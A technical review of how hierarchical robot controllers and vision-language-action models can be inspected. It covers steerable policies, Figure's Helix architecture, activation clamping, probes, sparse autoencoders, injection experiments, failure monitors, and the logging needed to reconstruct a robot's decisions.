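### Steerable Policies: one VLA, several kinds of command

Most VLAs train on short task labels such as "put the carrot in the pot". If the planner works out that the robot should grasp a particular spot, it has no command for that. Chen, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable Vision-Language-Action Policies for Embodied Reasoning and Hierarchical Control*, trained VLAs, which they call Steerable Policies, to accept six kinds of command:

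- whole tasks, such as "put the carrot in the pot"
- subtasks, such as "reach for the carrot"
- small motions, such as "move left" or "open gripper"
- gripper traces, which list image points for the gripper to follow
- points, such as "grasp the object at [x, y]"
- combinations of these

The training recordings came from Bridge, a dataset of real demonstrations by a WidowX robot arm. Vision models identified and tracked the objects and the gripper in each recording. A language model then divided the recordings into subtasks and wrote matching commands of every kind. This expanded about 38,000 task labels into 206,000 subtasks and nearly 2 million commands. For each frame, the training program picked one of the matching commands at random, so the network learned to connect the same motion with very different descriptions.

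The points use a scale from 0 to 255 across the image. If the image covers about 1 m of the rack, one unit is about 4 mm, so a target 6 cm below the cup is about 15 units too low. An engineer could see that error in the log and test it by sending the corrected point.

The tests consisted of more than 650 attempts on a real arm. In the test most relevant to interpretability, a person watched the robot and typed commands, waiting at least 2 seconds between changes. The person achieved nearly 100% success when every kind of command was available. Each kind used alone also did better than the ordinary task labels. Points and traces worked best for unfamiliar objects, because the VLA could reach a marked object even if it didn't recognise the name. The test shows that a skilled person can correct this VLA by changing the commands, but not that any operator could do so without practice.

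Chen and colleagues then trained a VLM to reason about the scene and issue the commands:

| Controller | Average success |
|---|---|
| OpenVLA, an ordinary VLA | 50.5% |
| π0.5 trained on the same robot data | 61.3% |
| A VLA that writes its reasoning before acting | 77.5% |
| Steerable Policy, planner without reasoning | 66.7% |
| Steerable Policy based on OpenVLA, planner with reasoning | 84.6% |
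| Steerable Policy based on π0.5, planner with reasoning | 83.7% |

The standard errors are 3 to 5 points, so the gains over the ordinary VLAs are clear, but the lead of about 7 points over the reasoning VLA could be due to chance.

In a third test, Gemini 3.0, a VLM without robot training, gave the commands on tasks with several steps. When Gemini could give only subtasks, the robot completed 64% of the steps on average. When Gemini could choose among several kinds of command, the robot completed 84%, or 78% if Gemini did not reason first. In one attempt, the robot confused a mushroom with a hammer. A planner limited to subtasks could only repeat "reach for the hammer", and the arm made the same mistake again. The planner that had more kinds of command available wrote "move right and up to the hammer handle".

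A command can produce motion that a person wouldn't expect from its wording. After "move left", an empty gripper often moves left and down towards an object, while a gripper that holds something may move left and up towards a container. Chen and colleagues trace this to common patterns in the demonstrations. An engineer who reads "move left" in a log and sees the hand descend might look for a fault in the motors, even though the VLA's response is consistent with its training. The method also needs varied demonstrations, and Chen and colleagues say it doesn't transfer easily to narrower datasets.

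### Helix 02: vectors above, joint targets below

Humanoid robots made by the company Figure pass latent vectors between their two upper levels. *Helix*, Figure's announcement of the first version of this system, describes two networks. System 2, a VLM with 7 billion parameters, processes images, the robot's state and spoken or written commands 7 to 9 times a second. It condenses everything relevant to the task into one latent vector. System 1, a network with 80 million parameters, receives the newest vector and its own camera images and produces motions 200 times a second. System 1 therefore uses each vector for about 22 to 29 cycles.

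Figure trained the two networks together, using errors in the motions to adjust System 1 and, through the vector, System 2. The networks can therefore develop whatever code works best, and the training doesn't reward a code that people can read. Retraining may also change what a given number in the vector means, so engineers' interpretation of one version may not apply to the next.

Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* extends the design to the whole body and adds System 0:

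| Part | What it does | What it sends down |
|---|---|---|
| System 2 | Interprets the scene and the request, and orders the steps | Latent vectors |
| System 1 | Processes cameras, touch and body position | Joint targets, 200 times a second |
| System 0 | Keeps balance and coordinates the body | Commands to the actuators, 1,000 times a second |

System 0 has 10 million parameters. Figure says it learned from more than 1,000 hours of human motion data and from simulation, and that it replaced 109,504 lines of hand-written C++. The line count doesn't measure how well anyone understood that code, and few people could keep so much of it in mind. But an engineer with a debugger could find the line that produced a particular command and change it, which isn't possible with a network because no single line produces the command.

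Figure also reports that a robot emptied and refilled a dishwasher in a four-minute run with 61 actions and no human help. The announcement gives no success rate for the task. Figure argues that separate controllers for walking and handling objects are slow and brittle. It calls Helix 02 a single neural system but describes three networks and two interfaces, which differ greatly in how much a person can check.

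If this robot closed its hand 6 cm below a cup, an engineer could start by comparing the joint targets with the measured angles. If the difference accounted for the 6 cm, the engineer would check System 0 or the hardware first, unless System 1 had learned to compensate for errors at lower levels.

If the arm reached its targets, the fault lies in System 1 or System 2, and it is hard to tell which. System 2 may have encoded the wrong hook in the vector, or the vector may have been correct and System 1 misjudged the height from its own cameras. Figure gives sentences such as "Carry the bowls to the counter" as examples of what System 2 can specify, but System 1 receives only the vector.

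In the first Helix, System 1 outputs not only motions but also a prediction of what percentage of the task it has completed, which could help engineers follow its decisions. If it predicted 95% while the robot's hand was empty, engineers would know the estimate was wrong, but not why. Figure could also train a model to translate the vectors into words. Those words would be a second network's interpretation, so engineers would have to test them, as they do written reasoning. They could do this by changing the vector.

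### Lost detail, ignored commands and old messages

The lower level can fail to carry out a command even when the command is readable. Chen and colleagues report that when the planner wrote "grasp the screw", the VLA failed to recognise the screw and picked up something else every time. In other cases, the planner named the correct next step, but the VLA grasped the object it had just put down. These attempts would look successful in a log that recorded only the commands.

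A lower level can also be right to ignore a command. In a simulated city, WayTrace's planner ordered a turn into a street closed by a construction fence. The path model did not draw a path through the fence, and the robot continued along the pavement until it could request another route. An operator needs to know that the lower level did not follow the command, and preferably why, before deciding whether to intervene.

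Messages can also be out of date when the robot acts on them. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, point out that the world keeps changing while a robot senses and computes, so a target that was right when the planner chose it can be wrong by the time the robot acts on it. WayTrace's path model takes about 1.5 seconds to run, and a robot moving at 1.1 m/s travels about 1.65 m in that time. The software fixes each path to positions on the ground, so the path stays in place as the robot moves, but it can't account for a pedestrian who appeared in the meantime. The navigation policy has to use newer depth images to avoid that person.

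A command in words can also become outdated. WayTrace needed two operator corrections, both because the planner kept or repeated a turn command after the robot had already turned. On an open plaza, the camera no longer showed the junction that the command referred to, so the path model kept drawing a turn. Patel and colleagues had reduced this problem by giving the path model earlier images as well as the current one. In simulated tests of single commands, this version succeeded in 94.7% of runs, compared with 74.7% for a version given only the current image, mainly because the version without earlier images often kept turning after completing a turn.

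Figure trained System 1 on newer observations than System 2, with a time gap that matches the delay on the robot. This prepares System 1 to use old vectors, but it doesn't help an engineer tell whether a particular vector was too old.

Each message about the cup should record when it was sent and when the image it is based on was taken. If somebody moves the cup to the upper hook just after the camera takes the image, a planner that needs 1.3 seconds will send a target on the lower hook, based on an image that is already 1.3 seconds old. With both times in the log, an engineer can compare the image's time with the moment the cup moved and see that the planner interpreted the image correctly but the image was out of date.

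## Can a neural network that covers several levels be read from the inside?

Researchers can partly read a neural network that covers several levels. They can tell from the activations of a vision-language-action model (VLA) which task it is doing and sometimes whether the attempt will fail, and they can change its motion by editing those activations. They can't yet follow a decision all the way from the camera image to the motors. These methods matter most when one network both chooses the step and generates the motion, because then there may be no message between levels to inspect.

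### Changing an arm's motion by clamping neurons

In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025) changed how a robot moved by fixing a few of its network's activations at chosen values. They worked with two VLAs, the 7-billion-parameter OpenVLA in simulation and the 3-billion-parameter π0-FAST on a UR5 arm.

Both are transformers, the design behind most language models. A transformer splits its input into tokens, such as patches of the image and words of the instruction, and passes a vector for each token through a stack of layers. One part of each layer adds something to that vector:

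added vector = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aₘvₘ

The a's are the activations of the layer's neurons and change with every input, while the v's are fixed after training. Each v has the same form as the vector from which the network produces its final output, so a program can calculate which words that v would make more likely. For example, the v of one neuron in PaliGemma, the VLM inside π0, makes "mouse", "keyboard" and "keys" more likely. Häon and colleagues used such word lists to find groups of neurons related to speed or height, without collecting any new robot data. They then clamped a group, meaning they overwrote its activations with one fixed number at every step.

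The simulation experiments covered ten tasks, run ten times each, for every combination of group size and clamping strength. The hand moved 27.73% further on average with "fast" neurons clamped than with "slow" ones, though the effect varied widely between settings. Clamping "up" neurons in the later layers alone worked almost as well as clamping them in all layers, while clamping them in the early layers did very little.

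For the UR5 arm, the team first trained π0-FAST on demonstrations of the arm carrying a toy penguin at different heights and a toy seal at different speeds. The instructions never mentioned height or speed. Clamping the "low" neurons made the arm carry the penguin lower than in any other condition, while clamping the "high" neurons made little difference. The pattern was the same for the "slow" and "fast" neurons. Adding a word such as "low" to the instruction had less effect than clamping these neurons, and clamping random neurons had little effect.

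In the speed test, however, the arm executed only the unedited motions. The team calculated the "slow" result from the motions the edited network would have commanded, so an edit changed the path of a physical arm only in the height test. The labels are also approximate. Häon and colleagues warn that a "slow" group can mix "slow and careful" with "slow and stuck", and that a neuron's meaning can shift between models and tasks.

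### Probes, autoencoders, steering and patching

Clamping is one kind of steering, which means changing activations on purpose while the network runs. Researchers combine it with three other methods.

A linear probe is a small formula that predicts a known quantity from the activations h:

prediction = w · h + b

To look for the cup's height, an engineer records activations at many moments when the height is known, fits w and b to predict the height from those activations, and tests the formula on new runs. If it predicts the height to within 1 cm, the height is easy to extract from the activations.

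A network may not use information that a probe can read from its activations. Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, trained probes on the late layers of five vision-language-action models (VLAs) to identify the kind of instruction the policy had received, such as a correct one or an empty one. The probes were right more than 99% of the time. Yet one of the five models, OpenVLA-OFT, completed 96% of its attempts on a set of object-moving tasks when the instruction was empty. Researchers can test whether a policy depends on what a probe detects by removing the probe's direction from the activations and running the task again. Grant and colleagues did this with probes that predicted the robot's motions, and the policy failed.

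Single neurons are hard to name because a network represents more quantities than it has neurons, so each neuron responds to a mixture. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that tries to separate them. It has a large set of features, each with a direction uᵢ, and rewrites an activation vector x as a sum of a few of them:

x ≈ constant + α₁u₁ + α₂u₂ + …

Training minimises the squared error of this reconstruction plus a penalty proportional to the sum of the α's. Suppose the features are "hand near the cup" with direction (1, 0), "hand closing" with (0, 1) and "arm descending" with (0.6, 0.8). The activation vector (1.2, 1.6) could be 1.2 of the first plus 1.6 of the second, or 2 of the third. Using the third alone gives a smaller penalty, because the α's sum to 2 instead of 2.8. Some versions drop the penalty and keep only the largest α's, 64 of them in the SAEs of Grant and colleagues.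 Training uses no labels, so a person or another program has to name the features afterwards by looking at the moments when each is active.

Activation patching copies activations from one run into another. An engineer could run the cup task once with the cup on the upper hook and once with it on the lower hook, then copy one layer's activations from the first run into the second. If the hand now reaches for the upper hook, those activations were enough to redirect it.

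| Method | What a positive result establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | The activations contain the information | Whether the network uses it |
| SAE | A feature is active when some condition holds | Whether the name is right, and whether the feature affects the motion |
| Steering | Changing the activation changes the behaviour | Whether it has that role in normal runs, since clamped values can be far outside the usual range |
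| Activation patching | The copied activations are enough to cause the change | What the numbers represent, and whether other activations could do the same |

### Injecting one task into another

Grant and colleagues extended patching from single moments to whole episodes, a method they call activation injection. They wanted to know whether a VLA acts on the object it is told to pick up or follows a path to where that object stood in training. Earlier benchmark results had raised the suspicion that VLAs do the latter. When the objects in a simulated scene were moved, π0.5's success rate fell from 92–98% to 8–38%, depending on the task set. The team studied π0.5, OpenVLA-OFT, X-VLA, SmolVLA and GR00T N1.5, and used ACT, a small policy without language input, as a control. They ran more than 420,000 episodes, nearly all in simulation.

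The procedure for π0.5 was:

1. Run task A successfully and record the activations of the last two of the action expert's 18 layers at every step.
2. Start task B, with its own scene.
3. At each step of B, overwrite the activations of those two layers with the ones from the same step of A. The overwriting covers the 50 positions that represent the coming motions and leaves the image and instruction tokens alone.
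4. Compare the resulting motions with those of the normal runs of A and B.

The comparison uses cosine similarity, which is 1 for two motions in the same direction and 0 for unrelated ones. A motion counts as overridden if its similarity to A exceeds its similarity to B by more than 0.05. The main override rate leaves out cases where the two similarities differ by 0.05 or less.

| Model | Override rate without near-ties | Override rate with near-ties | Success on task B |
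|---|---|---|---|
| X-VLA | 99.8% | 52.8% (hand velocity) | 0.0% |
| π0.5 | 99.6% | 99.6% | 2.6% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 96.4% | 77.9% | 5.0% |
| GR00T N1.5 | 57.0% | 6.7% (hand velocity) | 0.0% |
| SmolVLA | 52.1% | 52.1% | 0.0% |

Two figures in the third column are based on the hand's velocity instead of the commanded motion, so they aren't directly comparable with the rest. Still, only π0.5 has a high rate under every counting method the team used. Injection stopped every model from doing task B reliably, but in GR00T and SmolVLA it often didn't produce task A either. The ACT control doesn't help answer the question, because injection left its output identical to the last digit.

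Several checks support the π0.5 result. When the team injected random numbers of the same overall size, the motion resembled A in only 11 of 50 runs. When they blended the two sets of activations, a blend with a quarter of A's activations redirected 4 of 35 runs, and a blend with half redirected 34. All 54 runs were overridden whether the model was trained on all the demonstrations or a tenth of them.

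Shuffling the order of A's recorded steps still gave override rates of 70% to 87%, though, so the rate doesn't show that the robot repeated task A from start to finish. When whole paths were compared, the hand's path was closer to A's in 90.7% of runs on one set of tasks and 86.4% on another, but in only 45.8% on the longest tasks, where injection often cut the run short.

The choice of layers also makes a high rate likely for π0.5. Almost nothing in the action expert comes after its last two layers, so overwriting them removes nearly all of the camera's influence on the motion. π0.5 generates each motion by refining random noise. Grant and colleagues report that when they copied this noise along with the activations in simulation, the output matched the recorded motion exactly. Injection that also copies the noise is therefore close to playing back a recording. It establishes that the last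 layers hold a particular motion rather than a general idea such as "pick up the cup", but it shows little about how the earlier layers produced that motion.

### The arm that went to the old position

The team repeated the test on a physical UR10e arm. They trained π0.5 on 335 demonstrations of seven tabletop tasks, and it succeeded in 160 of 210 normal attempts. They then injected activations from the block-stacking task into the task of putting a soft toy in a bowl, and vice versa.

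| Condition | Stacked the blocks when told to move the toy | Moved the toy when told to stack the blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Injected activations | 26 of 26 | 18 of 26 |
| No injection | 0 of 24 | 0 of 25 |
| Random numbers of the same size | 0 of 25 | 1 of 23 |

In the eight runs where injection failed to produce the toy task, the arm did reach for the toy but couldn't grasp it.

The researchers then moved the object 10 to 15 cm from where it had stood during the recording. In all 50 trials, the arm went to the recorded position. It closed its hand on air if nothing was there, and if two blocks had swapped places, it stacked them smoothly but in the wrong colour order.

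This looks much like the case of the robot that closes its hand 6 cm below the cup, except that here the injection would cause the error. If an engineer recorded π0.5 taking the cup from the lower hook, moved the cup to the upper hook and injected the recording, the hand would close 6 cm too low. Without injection, the same policy on the UR10e reached for the moved object when it received the matching instruction. The 50 trials therefore can't establish that π0.5 ignores an object's position in normal use. The drop in success on the moved-object benchmark is better evidence for that, although it doesn't locate the cause inside the network.

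The first test for the cup needs no access to activations. The engineer moves the cup up and down the rack, runs the policy normally and sees whether the hand follows. If the hand keeps going to one height, the policy has probably memorised that height, which could be fixed relative to either the robot or the rack. Grant and colleagues acknowledge the same ambiguity in their simulated results and say that moving the entire scene would resolve it, but they did not try this.

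### Where the goal and the motion sit

A network that covers both planning and motor control may still have distinct levels inside it. Some evidence suggests that in VLAs with a separate action expert, the VLM selects the goal and the expert produces the motion.

SmolVLA shows the clearest contrast between the expert and the VLM part. Injecting activations into the expert gave an override rate of 78.6%, and the arm reached for the wrong places. Injecting them into the VLM part gave a rate of 25.6%, and the arm mostly stalled until time ran out. Probes also recovered much more about the robot's state from the expert than from the VLM part. In π0.5, a classifier identified the goal with at most 76.4% accuracy from the VLM's activations and at most 66.4% from the expert's. The gap is modest, and goal information is clearly present in both.

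A steering experiment makes a stronger case. Grant and colleagues replaced the instruction with meaningless filler words of the same length, in a scene where several tasks were possible. They then added one fixed direction to the VLM's activations at the filler words and counted how often π0.5 completed the chosen task:

| Instruction and edit | Completed |
|---|---|
| True instruction | 139 of 150 |
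| Filler, no edit | 12 of 150 |
| Filler, with the task's direction added | 113 of 150 |
| Filler, with a random direction of the same size | 6 of 150 |
| Filler, with another task's direction | 2 of 150 |

Edits to the language side also restored the goal in SmolVLA, X-VLA and GR00T, although the signal took a different form in each. The method failed on OpenVLA-OFT, which runs the image and the instruction through a single stack of layers. The team calculated each direction from runs of the same task in the same scene, so the edit restores a goal the policy can already carry out. They did not test whether the edit can override a competing instruction.

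From these results Grant and colleagues derive a rule for finding faults. A confident reach to the wrong place points to the action expert, while a failure to commit to any motion points to the VLM. By this rule, if a hand closes firmly 6 cm below the cup, the fault is in the action expert. However, the rule is based on faults that the team injected. A VLM that selected the lower hook by mistake could also send the hand confidently to the wrong place, so the rule suggests where to look first but doesn't prove where the fault is.

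### An accurate reconstruction that ruins the policy

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is useful for explaining a policy only if its features preserve the information the policy needs. Researchers can check this by replacing the network's original activations with the SAE's reconstruction and running the task.

Grant and colleagues first averaged π0.5's activations over the 50 positions that represent the coming motions. The SAEs trained on these averages had an R² above 0.95, so they reproduced more than 95% of the variation in the activations. When the reconstructions replaced the original activations, π0.5's success rate fell from 89.9% to 3.3%. SAEs that handled each position separately kept it at 81.3%.

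Averaging removes the differences between moments. If the hand should stay open for 40 motions and close for the last 10, the average is a hand one-fifth closed throughout. R² doesn't reflect this loss, because it measures how much of the variation the reconstruction captures, not whether the missing part matters for the grasp.

The other models did not follow the same pattern:

| Model | Normal success | SAE on each position | SAE on the average |
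|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 89.9% | 81.3% | 3.3% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 95.4% | 80.1% | 7.3% |
| X-VLA | 95.2% | 50.6% | 80.4% |
| SmolVLA | 67.3% | 67.2% | 66.4% |
| GR00T N1.5 | 83.9% | 80.0% | 82.6% |

Averaging works on X-VLA, but an engineer who applied it to π0.5 would be naming the features of a policy that can no longer do its tasks. Some of the damage comes from replacing the activations entirely. In single tests on three models, the team kept the original activations and added only the SAE's edit. On OpenVLA-OFT, for example, this raised success with the averaging SAE from 0% to 73.3%. The team reports no such test for π0.5.

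The original OpenVLA was even more sensitive to reconstruction error. It chooses each part of a motion from 256 discrete values, so a small error can make it choose the wrong one. SAE reconstructions with an R² of 0.87 to 0.96 reduced its success rate to zero at every layer except the last.

### How π0.5 and GR00T N1.7 respond to changed instructions

Wulff and Cangelosi (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, used patching to find out where language affects the action expert. They took 10,000 moments from recorded demonstrations in LIBERO-10, a set of ten long simulated tasks, and changed the instruction in five ways:

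- a synonym for a noun or verb
- a more general word, such as "fruit" for "apple"
- the opposite direction, such as "right" for "left"
- an object that isn't in the scene
- no instruction at all

For each change they measured the error M between the network's output and the demonstrated motion. They then copied in one layer's activations from the run with the original instruction:

effect of a layer = M(changed instruction, with the layer's original activations) − M(changed instruction)

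Suppose the error is 0.50 when "right" replaces "left", and copying in one layer's original activations lowers it to 0.30. The effect is −0.20, and that layer accounts for a good part of the difference.

Measuring each layer's effect exactly takes a separate run for every layer, so the researchers also used an estimate called attribution patching. It multiplies the change in a layer's activations by the slope of the error with respect to them. One calculation covers all the layers, but it assumes that the error changes linearly with the activations. For GR00T N1.7, the estimates agreed closely with the exact results, with a correlation of 0.946. For π0.5, the correlation was 0.089, which is no better than chance, and the estimate had the wrong sign for reversed directions. Claims about particular layers of π0.5 are therefore weak if they rest on the estimate alone.

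Both models reacted strongly to reversed directions and to a missing instruction, and less to general words and to objects that weren't there. In GR00T, the effects were largest in the early layers and varied with the position of the layers that read the VLM's output. In π0.5, they were spread over the earliest layers and some later ones.

The two studies agree that the instruction reaches π0.5's activations and that object names have little influence on its motion. When Grant and colleagues changed the object's name but kept the scene the same, the hand's final position did not change measurably. They also found that π0.5 completed the task in 96.7% of 30 runs in which the instruction told it not to. So π0.5 can respond to wording without following its meaning, as the driving model ORION did with its written reasoning.

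The two studies differ on how much a missing instruction matters. Wulff and Cangelosi found that the overall structure of π0.5's activations stayed much the same under most changes. They see this as support for the March 2026 version of the other study, which they summarise as finding that policies like π0.5 rely almost entirely on vision. The latest version of that study doesn't support such a strong claim. Without an instruction, π0.5's success rate fell from 86.4% to 56.6% on LIBERO-10, and from 92.6% to 5.8% on tasks that share one scene, where the goal can't be inferred from the image.

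Much of the difference comes from what each study measured. Grant and colleagues counted completed tasks. Wulff and Cangelosi never ran the robot, but compared the policy's output with recorded demonstrations. In these recordings the arm is often already moving towards the right object, which makes the next motion easier to predict from the image. When a robot runs, small errors at each step could also add up to a failed task. Wulff and Cangelosi used the original demonstration for comparison even when they changed the instruction, so a policy that correctly went right when told "right" would score as badly as one that became confused. They accept that their results show that language influences motion, not that the policy understands it correctly. The two studies also used different versions of GR00T, so their results for that model can't be compared directly.

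### Detecting failures while they happen

Two groups have used SAE features to detect failures during a run. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (Ahmed, Nag and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor called MIND. It trains an SAE on each token separately and gives a feature a name from a fixed list, such as "gripper near the bowl" or "gripper closing next". A name counts as reliable only if the condition it describes holds at least 90% of the times the feature is active in new episodes. At every step, the monitor records which named features are active, how long they have been active and how often they switch on and off. The failure score is a weighted sum of these measurements.

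The team compared MIND with a monitor that uses all the activations without naming them. AUROC is the probability that a failed attempt gets a higher score than a successful one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The percentages in brackets are the share of successful attempts that set off a false alarm.

| Policy and tasks | Named features | All activations |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, spatial tasks | 1.00 (3%) | 1.00 (2%) |
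| OpenVLA, object tasks | 0.89 (5%) | 0.91 (7%) |
| OpenVLA, goal tasks | 0.92 (5%) | 0.92 (7%) |
| LingBot-VLA, lifting a pot | 0.58 (4%) | 0.60 (4%) |
| LingBot-VLA, pressing a bell | 0.72 (2%) | 0.63 (3%) |
| π0.5, four simulated tasks | 0.991 (3%) | 0.988 (6%) |
| π0.5, physical arm, pot and lid | 0.70 (13%) | 0.74 (13%) |
| π0.5, physical arm, stacking cups | 0.60 (0%) | 0.61 (13%) |

Naming the features did little to reduce accuracy. On the simulated π0.5 tasks, MIND caught 99% of failures, compared with 95% for the other monitor, and its median detection delay was 10 steps after the failure began, compared with 25. The results on the physical arm are much weaker, and both monitors' uncertainty ranges include chance. Ahmed and colleagues attribute this to the operator, who stopped each failing attempt after about two seconds and so left little of the failure to detect. Another version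 of the monitor, chosen in advance, caught 8 of 11 failures on the pot task with one false alarm.

The named features can also help to explain a failure. In one example, the gripper closes short of a bowl, and an observer can't tell whether the policy misjudged the bowl's position or closed too soon. If "gripper closing next" is active while "gripper near the bowl" is not, MIND reports an early decision to close. The same check would help with the cup. If "hand near the cup" is active while the hand is 6 cm too low, the network probably has the wrong position. If it is inactive, the hand closed even though the condition that a behaviour tree would have checked was not met.

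These explanations aren't reliable yet. MIND identified the right type of failure in 15 of 48 OpenVLA failures and about a third of π0.5 failures. Ahmed and colleagues attribute this to a list of names that covers too few stages of a task.

They also tested the names by clamping features. On OpenVLA, the arm moved in the named direction for 12 of 14 motion features. On π0.5, the arm moved along the right axis but in the wrong direction. Clamping the feature for positive x reduced the share of steps in that direction from 36% to 6%. An engineer could correctly use that feature to predict the arm's motion and still push the arm the wrong way by turning the feature up.

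A late alarm can't prevent a failure, so Rogers, Lin and Brown (2026), in *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?*, measured warnings relative to a point of no return. They restored saved moments of simulated OpenVLA runs, let the policy continue from each one several times, and found the point after which it succeeded in at most about a tenth of the continuations. Their predictor uses SAE features averaged over the last 40 steps. Before the point of no return, it had an AUROC of 0.71, compared with 0.65 for raw activations, but the two uncertainty ranges overlap widely.

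| Alarm threshold | Failures caught in time | Successful runs with a false alarm | Median warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 88% | 64% | 190 steps |
| 0.7 | 55% | 25% | 160 steps |
| 0.9 | 33% | 14% | 70 steps |

An operator would have to accept either many needless stops or many missed failures. Some of the predictor's accuracy may also come from recognising the task. OpenVLA succeeded in 80% of attempts to put a book away and 12% of attempts to put two coffee pots on a stove, so identifying the task alone would help predict the outcome.

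Some individual features have a clear pattern. Of the 30 runs in which feature 480 was most active, 29 failed, and the robot was typically almost still beside an object it should have moved. Rogers and colleagues had a VLM describe such patterns and tested the descriptions on new clips. The average AUROC was 0.76, compared with 0.58 for descriptions assigned to the wrong features. Feature 480's link to failure is a correlation, so the feature may respond to a robot that is already stuck without helping to cause the failure.

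### Few robots and overlapping features

Nearly all of this evidence comes from simulation. The physical tests used three robot arms (a UR5, a UR10e and a Franka Panda), all on short tasks such as picking up, placing or stacking objects. None involved a walking robot or a humanoid whose network also keeps the robot balanced.

Another problem is redundancy. When Grant and colleagues removed one SAE feature at a time, success did not change in 28% of the feature and task combinations on SmolVLA and 92% on OpenVLA-OFT, presumably because other features carried the same information. So even if the robot still grasps the cup after an engineer removes the "hand near the cup" feature, the policy may depend on that information.

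Features may also apply only to the scenes they came from. Ahmed and colleagues cite earlier work in which Swann and colleagues classed at most one in ten SAE features as general and the rest as tied to particular episodes or scenes. Ahmed and colleagues attribute this to averaging over tokens, and the names they gave their own features did hold in new episodes. But an SAE that Grant and colleagues trained on X-VLA's activations in one simulator had an R² of 0.99 there and only 0.34 in another. An engineer who moves a policy to a new robot or workplace would need to test the features again, and perhaps train a new SAE.

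All of these methods also need the activations from the attempt being studied. If the robot didn't store them, an engineer has to recompute them from the same images and instruction, plus the same random noise for a policy like π0.5.

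## What must be recorded to reconstruct a decision afterwards?

To reconstruct a robot's decision, an engineer needs records from every level and a way to match them. A log of the joints can show that the hand stopped 6 cm below the cup, but not whether the planner, a skill or a learned policy commanded that height.

### What each level should log

For the cup task, the entries could be:

| | Planner | Skill sequencer | Motor controller |
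|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | The request, camera images | The plan step, sensor events | The target, joint measurements |
| Beliefs | The cup's position and when the robot measured it | Which conditions held at each tick | The arm's mass and dimensions |
| Options rejected | Other plans, with their costs or failed preconditions | Branches that failed | Commands that a safety filter changed |
| Command sent | The next plan step | The skill and its settings | The torque for each motor |
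| Result returned | Task completed or abandoned | Status, failure code, number of attempts | Tracking error, limits reached |
| Version | Planning software, map, network weights | Behaviour tree, skill code | Gains, calibration |

For each belief, the log has to contain the value that the planner used, not just a reference to it. A planner usually looks up the cup's position in a database that other programs keep updating. Suppose the log contains only a reference to the database entry, and the vision system corrects that entry a minute after the failed grasp. An engineer who follows the reference will find the right height and conclude that the planner was not at fault.

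A symbolic planner can log each plan it rejected. A neural network may have no such list, but designers can often log its second choice. If the vision system rated the lower hook at 0.55 and the upper hook at 0.45, an entry reading only "lower hook" wouldn't show how close the choice was.

The recorded version must identify a network's weights as well as the program that runs them, because retraining can change the robot's behaviour without changing the code.

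### From a motor command back to the plan

Shared identifiers connect these records. Suppose the request for the cup is number 7, and plan step 7.2 is "take the cup from the lower hook". The first grasp attempt is 7.2.1 and a retry is 7.2.2. The arm controller stores the attempt's number with every torque it commands.

An engineer can then start from the torque at the moment the hand stopped, read the number 7.2.1, and find that attempt in the sequencer's log. The engineer can use the same number to find plan step 7.2 and the cup position the planner used. It is also possible to search downwards, from a wrong plan step to all the motions it caused.

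Some commands have several sources, and the record needs an identifier for each. If a safety filter slowed the hand, for example, the final command depends on both the skill's request and the filter's rule. When one VLA covers several levels, the identifier can link a motion only to the images and instruction the VLA received, and to any written subtask it produced.

### Recording and tracing in ROS 2

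In ROS 2, the current generation of the ROS framework, a robot's software runs as separate programs, called nodes, which exchange messages on named channels, called topics. A standard tool, rosbag2, records the messages on chosen topics to a file, each with a timestamp. Engineers can later play the file back into a node, for example to check whether a corrected planner would have chosen the upper hook.

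The recorded file contains only what the nodes publish, so any rejected plans that the planner doesn't publish are lost. The file also doesn't show which incoming message led to which outgoing one.

Tracing helps with this second problem. *ros2_tracing* (2022) presents a tool that records events inside ROS 2. According to *A Survey of Real-Time Support, Analysis, and Advancements in ROS 2* (2026), these events include publishing messages and running callbacks, the functions that handle incoming messages. Tracing must add very little delay, because slowing a robot's programs can change the behaviour that engineers want to study. Researchers measured this delay by timing messages from publication to reception with the tool on and off.

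*Message Flow Analysis with Complex Causal Links for Distributed ROS 2 Systems* (2022) presents a method for tracing messages through nodes on several computers. The method finds direct links between received and published messages automatically, but a developer has to annotate the code to identify indirect ones.

Suppose a node receives the cup's position and stores it, and 0.1 seconds later a timer makes the node send a target to the arm. A trace would show that the timer triggered the target, but not which stored position the node used to compute it. Without an annotation linking the two, an investigator couldn't tell from the trace whether the position was out of date.

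The survey also describes a tracer that combines events from ROS 2 and the operating system into a graph showing the order and timing of callbacks. An engineer could use this graph to find out why a target reached the arm late, but would still need the recorded messages to learn what the target was.

### How much storage the records need

A humanoid robot with 30 joints might log four values for each joint: target angle, measured angle, speed and torque. With 8 bytes per value and 1,000 samples a second, this makes:

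30 × 4 × 8 × 1,000 = 960,000 bytes per second, or about 3.5 GB an hour

An 8-byte identifier in every sample adds less than 1%. A 500 GB drive would hold about six days of continuous operation.

A VLA's activations take up far more space. In π0's published design, both the VLM part and the action expert have 18 layers. Each layer of the VLM part produces 2,048 numbers per token. Each layer of the expert produces 1,024 numbers for each of 50 coming motions, and the expert runs ten times to refine them. Suppose the robot has three cameras with 256 tokens each, the instruction takes 32 tokens, and the network generates new motions twice a second. At 2 bytes per number, the storage is:

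| Part | Numbers each time | Storage per hour |
|---|---|---|
| VLM | 800 × 2,048 × 18 = 29.5 million | 425 GB |
| Action expert | 50 × 1,024 × 18 × 10 = 9.2 million | 133 GB |

The total is about 160 times the size of the joint log, and it covers only the output of each layer. The neurons that Häon and colleagues clamped are inside the layers. Recording them in π0's VLM part would add eight times as many numbers as that part's layer outputs.

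Storing the network's inputs takes much less space. Three uncompressed images of 224 by 224 pixels take 0.45 MB, so recording two sets a second takes about 3.3 GB an hour. The instruction, joint positions and random noise add little. An engineer can then rerun the network on the stored inputs for the few seconds that matter.

The rerun needs exactly the same weights, and even then a different processor may round some numbers differently. The robot should therefore also store the motions the network produced. If the rerun reproduces them, the recomputed activations are probably close to the originals.

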